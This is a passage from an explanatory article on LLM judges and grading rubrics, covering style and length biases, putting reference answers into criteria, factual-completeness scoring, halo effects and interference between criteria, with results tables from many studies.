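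In another of the paper's experiments, the researchers took answers from their highest-scoring model, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, changed them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o mini judge the results.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
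| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

An answer that was wrong on an important point thus kept 87% of its score, though correctness was one of the listed criteria. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers changed a single fact by hand, while a model rewrote the entire text for the other versions. Compression may also have removed useful explanation, even though the instructions prohibited dropping any factual claims. But few people would prefer a polite wrong answer to a rude correct one by such a margin, and Feuer and colleagues reasonably conclude that the judge applied priorities that weren't in its instructions. They call these implicit biases, as opposed to explicit ones that the instructions introduce. They also warn that their results come from one benchmark and may not apply to others.

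Those judges are now old, and later studies disagree about how much has changed. The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict. On 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, the correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, which is practically zero.

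*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used constructed pairs of answers. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges got a minimal prompt and could declare a tie, which was the correct verdict for all these pairs. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so it runs from −1 to 1. Five judges appear in both studies.

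| Judge | Length, ordinary pairs (Norman and colleagues) | Length, padded pairs (Soumik) | Markdown, same content (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The columns use different measures, so their values aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is large. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no sign of favouring length in one study and a clear preference for padding in the other. Both results can be right because ordinary answers differ in many ways that give a judge better reasons than length to choose between them. A correlation can also be near zero if the judge rewards length in some cases and penalises it in others. Soumik made the content equal, so the answers differed only in length and formatting.

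This suggests that polish works largely as a tie-breaker, which fits the shop's case. A judge without the policy can't check whether 30 days or 60 is correct, so its verdict depends on style. A bias too small to notice on a general benchmark can therefore determine the verdict when the judge can't check the facts.

People like tidy formatting too, though less than most of these judges do. On 30 of the markdown pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, and the other four judges ranged from 73% to 97%.

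Norman and colleagues caution that their result doesn't prove the problem has gone, because they used a single prompt for comparing pairs and turned off reasoning in the models that have it. Chen and colleagues add that length can influence an evaluation through the labels instead of the judge. They contrast the audit with a dataset where a rule based only on an answer's length reproduces the labels better than the judge does. Validating judges on such a dataset would favour those that track length.

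More capable judges seem to resist padding better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) added the same harmless filler to answers from LLMBar, a test set in which the worse answer is often superficially appealing. Verbosity bias was 0.547 for the tiny Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax's models. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases, including length, appeals to authority and an assertive tone, and found that most judges had severe ones. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly susceptible to several. That model dates from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best judges of late 2026, but many evaluations still use older or smaller models because they are cheap.

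### When good writing should not count

Whether polish is a bias depends on the construct. Two studies of student writing show this from opposite sides.

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) studied a test of professional skills such as teamwork, in which students write how they would handle a difficult situation. Scores are not meant to depend on spelling, grammar or style. GPT-5-series models check each response for specified features, such as ways of resolving a conflict between colleagues, and a regression formula fitted to human ratings converts those features into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers altered 545 responses from 318 students and scored them again.

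| Alteration | Mean score | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| Whole response repeated | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| Scenario restated in other words | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Cohen's d expresses a difference in units of the scores' spread, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. Restating the scenario made responses 77% longer but did not improve the score. Repeating the response lowered the score, whereas repetition had raised scores by almost a full point on a six-point scale in an earlier system based on an older kind of language model. Random typing errors had little effect until they affected about a third of all characters. The stock phrase, which is the closest thing in the study to empty polish, did raise the score slightly.

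Vocabulary and sentence structure had only a slight effect. When a model rewrote the responses for readers at about third-grade level, the mean score fell to 2.89, while a version at thirteenth-grade level scored 3.22. A preference for sophisticated prose could explain this difference, but the simplest version was also about a fifth shorter than the originals, so it may have lost some content.

This is good evidence that polish can have little effect on an LLM-based score. Unlike "helpful, factual, and clear", the system defines what to look for and combines the findings with a fixed formula, so the weight of each quality isn't left to the LLM. Walsh and Ivan didn't compare it with a vaguely worded version, so the study can't show that these features made the difference. Both authors work for the company that runs the test, and they examined only one system. The test also has no equivalent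 of the 60-day claim, since its answers describe what a student would do and are rarely true or false.

The other study, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), analysed scores for 30 Korean argumentative essays, six by students and 24 by GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1. The raters were three undergraduates in Korean language and literature, so the study shows the effect of a rubric without any LLM judge. The rubric had 16 criteria worth 100 points, with 50 for expression, 40 for content and 10 for organisation. Park and Han adapted it from the official Korean framework, which gives expression only 10 points out of 45.

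The LLM essays averaged 71.79 points and the student essays 53.44. The criteria for spelling and appropriate register accounted for 8.19 points of the 18.35-point gap, or 44.7%. Every rater gave every LLM essay full marks for spelling. The students did better on creative content (4.44 points against 1.39) and on natural Korean phrasing (3.89 against 2.71).

The LLM essays would have won even without the points for expression, because they also led on content and organisation. With the remaining points rescaled to 100, the LLM essays would average about 71 and the students' essays about 51, a slightly wider gap than before. The choice of criteria within each category matters more than the weight given to expression. If only natural phrasing and the two creativity criteria counted, the students would win by about 39 to 19 on the same scale. That ranking would be unreliable, because the three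 raters agreed poorly on these criteria.

The sample is small, and the raters knew that most of the essays might come from LLMs. They had helped write the rubric after seeing which earlier essays were by models, and they guessed each essay's source while scoring it. More important for the problem of polished falsehoods, the rubric covers whether an essay's evidence is appropriate, sufficient and deep, but none of its 16 criteria explicitly covers whether the evidence is true. An essay with an invented statistic could come close to full marks if the raters didn't count the statistic as inappropriate evidence.

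### Wording, judge or missing source text

The missing policy is the most serious fault for the shop. Even a more capable judge with a better-worded rubric can't verify a private fact it has never seen. The LED and SD card errors were different because the judges already had the information needed to check them.

A vague instruction can work fairly well if the judge is also given the source text. In the RAGTruth experiment by Asgari and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught most of the unfaithful responses even without a list of checks. A strong judge that could read the shop's policy would therefore probably notice the conflict between 30 days and 60.

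A judge that notices an error still has to decide how much it should lower the score. That depends on the shop's priorities, which only the rubric's wording can convey. The source text also contains no instruction to look for what an answer leaves out, and judges in the security experiment mostly missed such omissions when they had only a brief instruction.

The judge model matters most when neither the source nor the rubric separates the answers, because its preferences for formatting and length then determine the verdict. Better prompts can reduce these effects. Soumik combined a rubric of five criteria with step-by-step reasoning and a second run with the answers in reverse order. This raised agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It is unclear how much the rubric contributed, since step-by-step reasoning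 alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points.

The shop could find out why the wrong answers win by scoring a few dozen pairs like the two answers above under four prompts: the old and the new wording, each with and without the policy. If adding the policy to the old wording is enough to make the wrong answers lose, the missing text was the main problem. If they lose only when the wording changes as well, the judge could detect the errors but gave them too little weight. If they still win with both changes, the judge itself is the likely problem. The new wording without the policy tests whether the judge guesses, because any points it awards would depend on comparing the answer with a text it doesn't have.

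## Putting the correct answer into the rubric

The shop in the return-policy example could stop its judge from guessing by adding the policy to the prompt. When a question has one known answer, the rubric writer can put that answer in the criterion itself.

### Three criteria for one fact

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Canada, and it replies "Toronto". A judge could apply any of these criteria:

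- The answer is accurate.
- The answer names the capital of Canada.
- The answer names Ottawa as the capital of Canada.

With the criterion "the answer is accurate", the judge has to choose which claims to check and then recall the facts. "Names the capital of Canada" specifies the claim, but the judge still has to recall the right city. A very literal judge might pass "Toronto" because the answer names a city as the capital. With "States that the capital of Canada is Ottawa", the judge only has to compare the answer with the fact in the criterion.

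Almost any LLM can name the capital of Canada, so all three criteria would probably work here. The choice between them matters when the fact is obscure, recent or private, or when the judge is a small model.

The Ottawa example comes from *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of rubrics as training rewards. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write yes-or-no criteria for thousands of prompts and gave it a list of tips. According to the tips, "the response must be accurate" is too vague, each criterion must include all the information needed to apply it, and a judge must be able to verify it without an external search. A criterion about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics should therefore list the winners (Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz and Anne L'Huillier) and accept any of them.

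*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reuses these tips almost word for word but adds a rule that a criterion must not answer the question directly. For the question "What is the capital of Canada?", no criterion can satisfy both the tips and this rule. The paper's judging prompt also forbids using external knowledge, so a judge that follows it can't apply the criterion "names the capital of Canada".

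One example is a multiple-choice law question about whether a student's reputation for dishonesty is admissible in a lawsuit for malicious prosecution. An early criterion was that the answer "correctly considers the legal elements" of the claim. The refined version lists them: a criminal case, an outcome in the plaintiff's favour, no probable cause, and malice. An LLM judge can apply the refined version without knowing the law. But none of the ten final criteria names the correct option, so an answer could explain the law well, choose the wrong option and still pass.

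A rubric written without the correct answer can make a judge less accurate. Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o as both rubric writer and judge on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions in areas such as mathematics and reasoning. GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with rubrics it had written from the question alone, and 66.8% with rubrics it had written after also being given sample answers. Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to generic criteria that distract the judge. GPT-4o may also have been unable to answer many of the questions, and so unable to put the correct answers into its rubrics.

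### Official answers in Taiwanese exams

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) measured how much an official answer contributes compared with the rest of the rubric. The study used 24 open-ended questions in eight subjects from three Taiwanese national examinations, set between 2024 and 2026. Ten questions called for short answers, ten for essays and four for drawings, which the models described in words. GPT-5.6 Sol read the exam boards' published files and extracted each question, along with any official answer, criteria and score levels.

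The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, and Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range one, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The same six configurations wrote the answers. Lin added a blank answer sheet, which scored zero every time, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99.0% of full marks.

The choice among these six judges explained 0.2% of the variance in scores, while differences between the answers explained 95.6%. Two more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores as the cheaper ones.

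Lin then removed parts of what the judges received for the twelve questions with the more detailed rubrics. The table shows the results for the six cheaper judges. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between answers, so at 1 the judges would be interchangeable. Spread is how far apart the judges placed different writers' answers, relative to the full rubric.

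| What the judge received besides the question and answer | ICC | Rise in scores (share of full marks) | Median spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 | | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 0.016 | 114% |
| Nothing | 0.628 | 0.074 | 68% |

Removing the criteria and levels made no measurable difference to reliability. Removing the official answer as well made the judges more generous and less consistent. The effect depended on whether a judge could work out the answer without help. Spread did not fall on a mathematics question (108%) or a civics question (102%), but it fell to between 30% and 36% on questions that a judge could check only against the official answer. Reasoning effort also began to matter, because a judge without the answer has to solve the problem first.

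The study's title is a little misleading because Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, and that answer accounted for nearly all of the effect. If an official answer exists, the evaluator should put it in the prompt before refining the descriptions of score levels. A short physics question may need no other wording than "Give marks for agreement with the official answer."

The evidence for this is limited. Three of the twelve questions were essays with no published official answer, so they can't show what such an answer contributes. The spread figures come from the five questions where the writers' answers clearly differed in quality. No human marked the answers, so the results measure reliability but not validity.

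A reference answer also doesn't settle how much credit a partly correct answer deserves. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade short science answers using a reference answer and grading guidelines. It matched the human label 76% of the time when the only labels were "correct" and "incorrect", but only 57% with five labels, such as "partially correct" and "irrelevant". Five labels are harder to match by chance, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also fell from 0.51 to 0.34. In a few cases where the student's whole answer was the word "solution", the judge reconstructed the correct reasoning from the reference answer and gave credit for it.

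### Judges that overrule the reference

A reference answer helps only if the judge compares the response with it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges by replacing correct references with wrong ones. If the reference for a question about goalkeepers changed from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, the judge was supposed to accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon".

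When the reference answers to science questions were replaced with random ones of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Qwen3-30B did about as badly, but its reasoning version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%, and GPT-5 from 97.6% to 95.3%. Accuracy fell most when the answer being judged matched the wrong reference, because judges often rejected it anyway. The problem nearly disappeared when the replacement agreed with the judge's prior beliefs, which suggests that the judges understood the task but relied more on their own knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) reports the same tendency in GPT-4o from a small comparison with human annotators.

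Rejecting an absurd reference is arguably sensible, but a judge that does so can also reject a correct one when a fact has changed since its training. A judge that always follows the reference will carry any mistake in it into the grades, so the reference's accuracy matters more with a judge like GPT-5.

### Essays and advice

Lin's result may not carry over to essays. In that study, the six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another whether the judge had a detailed rubric or none. Without human marks, there is no way to know whether the essays were equally good or the judges failed to distinguish them.

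An official answer can leave the hardest grading decision open, even in a field with fixed rules. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three Thai bar examiners and 26 LLM judges the same 15 law answers, with the official answers and grading regulation. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the section of the law that decided the case. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. The official answer includes the missing section, but the regulation doesn't specify the penalty for leaving it out. Of the 26 LLMs, 22 gave scores in or near the first two examiners' range, and none matched the third examiner's stricter reading. The LLMs' agreement could make the penalty look settled when the examiners disagreed about it.

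For open-ended tasks, criteria can matter more than a reference answer. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) used BiGGen Bench, which has handwritten criteria for each task and covers skills such as planning and following instructions. They measured how well GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores, and how consistent its scores were over five runs (Krippendorff's alpha).

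| What GPT-4o received | Correlation with human scores | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.908 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.921 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.909 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 |

Removing the criteria did more harm than removing the reference, and Llama 3.1 70B showed the same pattern. The contrast with Lin makes sense because an official answer to a chemistry question contains most of what a marker needs, while a sample plan is only one of many good plans. The two studies also used different measures. GPT-4o's consistency hardly changed without the criteria, so a study of consistency alone would have missed the harm. Lin measured agreement between judges, which could also miss such harm.

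References can also help with tasks whose answers can't be verified. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), average agreement between 11 open-weight judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4% when they had a reference answer. Some of that rise could come from the judges all favouring responses that resembled the same reference.

*AbGen* (2025) has a useful procedure for limiting this pull towards the example. Its human raters scored plans for ablation studies, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. They first scored each plan without the reference, because a reasonable plan might differ from it. They then saw the reference and corrected their scores for anything they had overlooked. An evaluator could run an LLM judge in the same two steps, although *AbGen* used the procedure only with people.

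### GAMUT and factual completeness

Many factual questions have a long list of acceptable points instead of a single answer. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, GAMUT, for such questions. It measures factual completeness, which is how much of the information in a complete answer a response includes. Each of its 1,813 questions is about a photo, usually taken with smart glasses. A typical question asks what a dish is, what its main ingredients are and how to make it.

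The rubrics have two levels because a simple checklist can't express the structure of a good answer, but judges apply simple checks more consistently. The first level describes a complete answer using five types of item: single facts, lists in which every entry is required, flexible lists from which some entries are enough, ordered processes, and relationships. Each item is labelled answer-critical, valuable or context. Fixed rules then turn the items into the second level, a checklist that averages 15 checks per question. For example, a critical list of seven suitable dishes becomes one critical check for naming at least two of them and a valuable check for each of the seven.

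The judge gives one of four verdicts on each check. The examples here are for a check that requires the plant species *Daviesia longifolia*.

| Verdict | Value | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meets | 1 | *Daviesia longifolia* |
| Partially meets | 0.5 | A *Daviesia* species |
| Missing | 0 | Nothing about the species |
| Contradicts | −2 | *Bossiaea ensata*, from another genus |

If M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with each verdict, in that order, the score for one level of importance is

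(M + 0.5P − 2C) / (M + P + S + 2C)

With six critical checks, an answer that meets four and omits two scores 4/6, or 0.67. One that meets five and contradicts the sixth scores (5 − 2) / (5 + 2), or 0.43, although it contains more correct information. A model that has met four checks would need to be about 70% confident in a guess at a fifth for the guess to raise its expected score. The final score weights critical checks at 0.6, valuable ones at 0.3 and context at 0.1.

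Chen and colleagues tested 14 models with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. These are six of the results, in percentages. The remaining checks were partially met.

| Model | GAMUT score | Met | Missing | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 55.2 | 29.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 45.3 | 38.6 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 52.1 | 30.5 | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 29.7 | 54.3 | 3.4 |
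| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0 | 39.4 | 39.8 | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 14.2 | 68.3 | 8.3 |

Every model left out far more than it got wrong, but the penalty for contradictions still affects the ranking. GPT-4o's share of checks met was almost ten percentage points lower than Qwen3-VL 235B's, yet it scored slightly higher, partly because it contradicted fewer checks and partly because it did better on the critical ones. Some omissions occur because the model doesn't recognise the object in the photo. When the question named the object, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose to 73.7%.

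Claude Opus 4.8, used as a second judge, produced the same ranking with scores within 1.8 points. Qwen3-VL 235B gave scores 4 to 11 points higher but produced broadly the same ranking. Neither Gemini nor Claude favoured its own answers when judging.

However, Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and rubrics, which people then revised, and Gemini models took three of the top four places. They may be the best models for this task, but rubrics drafted by Gemini could also favour facts that Gemini models tend to mention. Changing the judge wouldn't reveal this because every judge uses the same rubrics.

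### Listed facts and false claims

A rubric that lists expected facts measures how many of them an answer includes. Chen and colleagues call this recall, as opposed to precision, which is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. An answer can have high recall and low precision, or the reverse.

GAMUT penalises a false claim only if it contradicts one of the checks. Naming a dish outside the list of seven "neither helps nor hurts", whether the dish is a good suggestion or invented. Extra steps also don't affect the checks on the order of a process. An answer about jollof rice could therefore list the right ingredients and invent a story about the dish's origin without penalty, unless a check covered the origin.

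The opposite error is to fail a correct answer that the rubric's author didn't foresee. Unnecessary checks caused correct security reports to fail, and a single reference answer can have the same effect. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), one question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", annotated as asking who played the girl in the 2003 film. A model replied that the two characters have no names, which correctly answers a more obvious reading of the question. Following the reference would have meant failing this reasonable answer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the reference and accepted it. The paper counts this as the judge's only error in 30 verdicts, though it concedes that the reply is hard to fault.

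A flexible list reduces this problem by accepting several answers, but it can't include a good answer that nobody thought of. The author could tell the judge to accept equivalent answers that aren't on the list. The judge would then have to decide for itself which answers are correct, which is what the list was meant to avoid.

Catching false claims outside the list takes a separate criterion, such as "no statement conflicts with the policy below". The advice to make criteria self-contained is hard to follow here, because a criterion can name Ottawa but can't list every false statement that an answer might make. Without a source, "contains no false statements" means the same as "the answer is accurate", and a judge that isn't allowed to use outside knowledge can't apply it. The judge prompt in Shen and colleagues' study includes only the answer and one criterion, so any source would have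 to be part of the criterion.

Supplying the source is easy when an answer describes a shop's one-page policy or summarises a known article, but no single document covers everything that an answer giving general advice might claim. Many precision measures split an answer into separate claims and search the web for evidence on each, but Chen and colleagues object that web search is noisy. A partial solution that takes less work is to write criteria for errors that the rubric's author expects. The leaf rubric could include "does not say that frost causes the red colour", which a judge can check from the answer alone. This would catch the frost mistake but miss any error that the author hadn't thought of.

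## Several criteria and one score

Most rubrics split "quality" into named criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and completeness. A developer can then see, for example, that a chatbot writes clearly but gets facts wrong. This works only if the judge's scores reflect separate qualities. All three scores could instead reflect one overall assessment of the answer.

### The halo effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, when he found that officers' general impressions of their men seemed to influence their ratings of separate qualities. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The ratings for intelligence correlated at .64 with those for character, .58 with leadership and .51 with physique, although a cadet's build is a poor guide to his intelligence. Thorndike considered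 correlations like these too high, and too similar to one another, to reflect the men's real qualities.

The same check works for an LLM judge. An evaluator has it score a few hundred answers on each criterion, then calculates the correlation between each pair of scores. If accuracy and clarity scores have a correlation near 1, the clarity score adds almost no information.

However, a high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, because good answers are often good in several ways. Someone who understands why leaves change colour is more likely to explain it correctly and clearly. Psychologists call this real connection between qualities "true halo" and use "illusory halo" for the extra correlation that comes from the rater's general impression.

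Real correlations between qualities are hard to separate from those that raters introduce. In the experiment reported in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the real correlations varied widely from set to set. The correlations between their ratings changed only a little, so they were a poor guide to the real ones. *Nature and consequences of halo error* (1993) recommended that applied researchers stop using halo indices as outcome measures for the time being.

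*LLM Judges as Raters* (August 2026) tries to remove the real connection statistically. A model predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. Suppose it predicts 120 points for both an essay's grammar and its argument, but a judge gives 160 for each, 40 more than predicted. If a judge's scores for different criteria regularly miss the predictions in the same direction, a general impression of the essay is a likely cause.

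In the study, twelve judges scored essays from Brazil's school-leaving exam on five criteria. The ordinary correlations between criteria averaged between .48 and .79, depending on the judge. The correlations between prediction errors were much lower, from .15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to .49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Much of the ordinary correlation therefore came from something other than halo.

Human raters may show as much halo as LLM judges. On two sets of American student essays, no LLM judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two trained human raters. But an earlier comparison in the same study, which used different essays for judges and humans, suggested that the judges showed more. The human raters' halo values also rose from .00–.26 to .36–.59 when the statistical model included the LLM judges. Halo values from different studies are therefore not comparable, and it is unclear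 whether LLM judges show more halo than people.

### Deriving the overall verdict from the criteria

If a judge bases its overall verdict on its criterion scores, the verdict should be calculable from those scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (September 2025) on Arena-Hard-Auto, the 500-question benchmark from the earlier study of style and correctness. As in that study, the judge compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. It then considered how much each criterion should count and gave an overall verdict. All six judgments used a five-point scale from much worse to much better.

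The researchers looked for the weights that best reproduced the overall verdicts:

overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + error

R² is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that this formula reproduces. If a judge always took a weighted average with the same weights, R² would be 1, whatever the weights were. A second version of the formula lets criteria interact, so that, for example, completeness can count for more when an answer is correct. Feuer and colleagues call the higher of the two R² values schematic adherence.

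| Judge | Unexplained variation in overall verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

These figures probably exaggerate how far the judges departed from their own criterion scores. The judges' instructions were to choose weights to suit each question. A judge that puts correctness first for a mathematics problem and style first for a poem is following those instructions, but a formula with one set of weights can't reproduce its verdicts. DeepSeek also often failed to give its scores in the required format. In its two runs without reasoning, the researchers' program could not read about 13% and 17% of the scores and recorded them as "no preference". Still, all the judges had the same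 instructions about weights, so those instructions alone are unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek.

Feuer and colleagues also found that the criteria were nearly interchangeable. The rank correlation, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. They call this factor collapse, meaning that several named criteria behave like a single underlying factor.

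True halo could account for much of this. The judges in that run compared answers from models that included versions of GPT-4 and OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022. A model that struggles to write a coherent paragraph will lose on correctness, completeness and style, even with a perfect judge. A stronger test would use models of similar ability, or answers edited to change only one quality.

The benchmark's published ranking hides these problems. It converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, and after the conversion the criteria explain 99.8% of the variation. Each rating pools hundreds of verdicts, so much of their noise cancels out. A leaderboard can therefore look very stable even if nobody could explain why the judge preferred a particular answer.

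### Criteria that affect one another

A developer can put the whole rubric into one prompt or make a separate call to the judge for each criterion. One prompt is cheaper, but the other criteria in the prompt can then change the judge's verdict on any one of them. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (August 2026) calls this rubric interference.

A judge may agree that a chatbot's medical advice "tells the patient to see a doctor", but reject that criterion for the same advice when it is listed after "gives the emergency number". The study describes four ways to detect such changes in judgment: scoring a criterion alone and then with the full list, comparing a short list with a longer one, shuffling the list, and adding criteria from an unrelated conversation.

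The main test compared verdicts on single criteria with verdicts on the full list. These results are for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria, and use at most ten criteria per conversation.

| Judge | Verdicts that stayed the same | Conversations with no changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 34% |
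| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 36% |

Random variation can't explain the changes, because each model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when it repeated the same task. The right-hand column looks worse than the middle one mainly because small error rates compound over several criteria, as they did with the security reports. If ten independent verdicts each have an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all ten stay the same only about 30% of the time. Qwen3-32B changed about one verdict in nine, and the changes were spread over many conversations.

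Interference is broader than the halo effect, which pulls the scores for one answer towards each other. Interference can move a verdict in either direction, and the order of the criteria alone can cause it.

The researchers reduced interference by training each judge to reproduce its own single-criterion verdicts when it scored the full list. For Qwen3-8B, this raised agreement between single-criterion and full-list verdicts from 77.4% to 91.4% on ResearchQA, a set of science questions. For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, agreement barely changed (88.7% before and 88.1% after). Because the judge is trained on its own verdicts, one that misreads a criterion when scoring it alone will learn to misread it in a list too.

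Scoring each criterion in a separate call also reduces halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, this lowered the median correlation between prediction errors from .31 to .16 for six cheaper judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used separate calls in its main runs for this reason. Some halo remains, probably because the judge still reads the whole answer each time, so elegant prose can affect the accuracy score even when accuracy is the only criterion in the prompt.

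The benefit of scoring each criterion in a separate call depends on how the developer uses the scores. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score criteria one at a time, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of models stayed largely the same. Separate calls may therefore be unnecessary for a leaderboard, but they matter more when a developer wants to know whether a chatbot's problem is accuracy or clarity.

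### Holistic and analytic rubrics

In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (May 2026), Huynh, Shelby and colleagues tested whether a judge agrees with people more closely when it scores simple criteria instead of overall quality. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score three sets of school essays and a collection of model responses to detailed instructions. People had already scored all of these texts with both holistic and analytic rubrics.

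They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares how two raters order every pair of answers. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means the raters put three quarters of the pairs in the same order.

Each cell below gives GPT-4o's agreement with human scores, then Llama's. For the essays, the analytic columns are averages over the four or five criteria.

| Material | One overall score | Criteria in separate calls | All criteria in one call |
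|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 1 | 0.44 / 0.58 | 0.45 / 0.54 | 0.44 / 0.52 |
| Essay set 4 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.64 |
| Essay set 6 | 0.63 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.58 / 0.57 |
| Following instructions | 0.54 / 0.47 | 0.46 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.17 |

Splitting quality into criteria didn't generally improve agreement with people's scores. The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because overall scores are compared with people's overall scores and criterion scores with people's criterion scores. People may also agree less with each other on a criterion such as word choice, which would limit how closely any judge could match them.

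Huynh and colleagues suggest that analytic rubrics help when the holistic rubric is very complex, as it was for essay set 1. GPT-4o's results partly fit this explanation, but Llama agreed with people more closely when it used the complex holistic rubric.

Asking all the yes-or-no questions about an instruction in one call gave the worst result. Both judges then leaned heavily towards "yes", whatever the question was. In separate calls, their answers were distributed more like the human annotators'.

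The way the researchers combined the answers may also have lowered agreement. For the instructions, they used the share of questions answered "yes", which gives every question the same weight. If someone asks for a four-line poem about rain and gets a four-line poem about snow, the response passes two of the three checks. Most people would probably give it a low overall score, because the subject matters more than the number of lines.

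Adding examples raised GPT-4o's agreement more than splitting the criteria did. With some background and three scored essays in the prompt, its average agreement on essay set 1 rose from 0.45 to 0.54, while Llama's fell from 0.54 to 0.52.

### Two rubrics for the same essays

Essay set 1 also shows that "essay quality" can refer to different constructs in two rubrics. Students aged 13 and 14 wrote these persuasive essays in 45 minutes. Under the original holistic instructions, raters had to ignore errors in spelling, punctuation, grammar and usage, because the students had no chance to revise. Other researchers later wrote an analytic rubric for the same essays, and one of its five criteria, conventions, covers such errors.

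An essay with a persuasive argument and a spelling mistake in every line might get 5 out of 6 under the first rubric. The second might give it 5 for ideas and 2 for conventions, so its average would be lower than that of a duller essay with perfect spelling. Both results are correct under their own rubrics. A school assessing reasoning under time pressure needs the first rubric, and one assessing written English needs the second.

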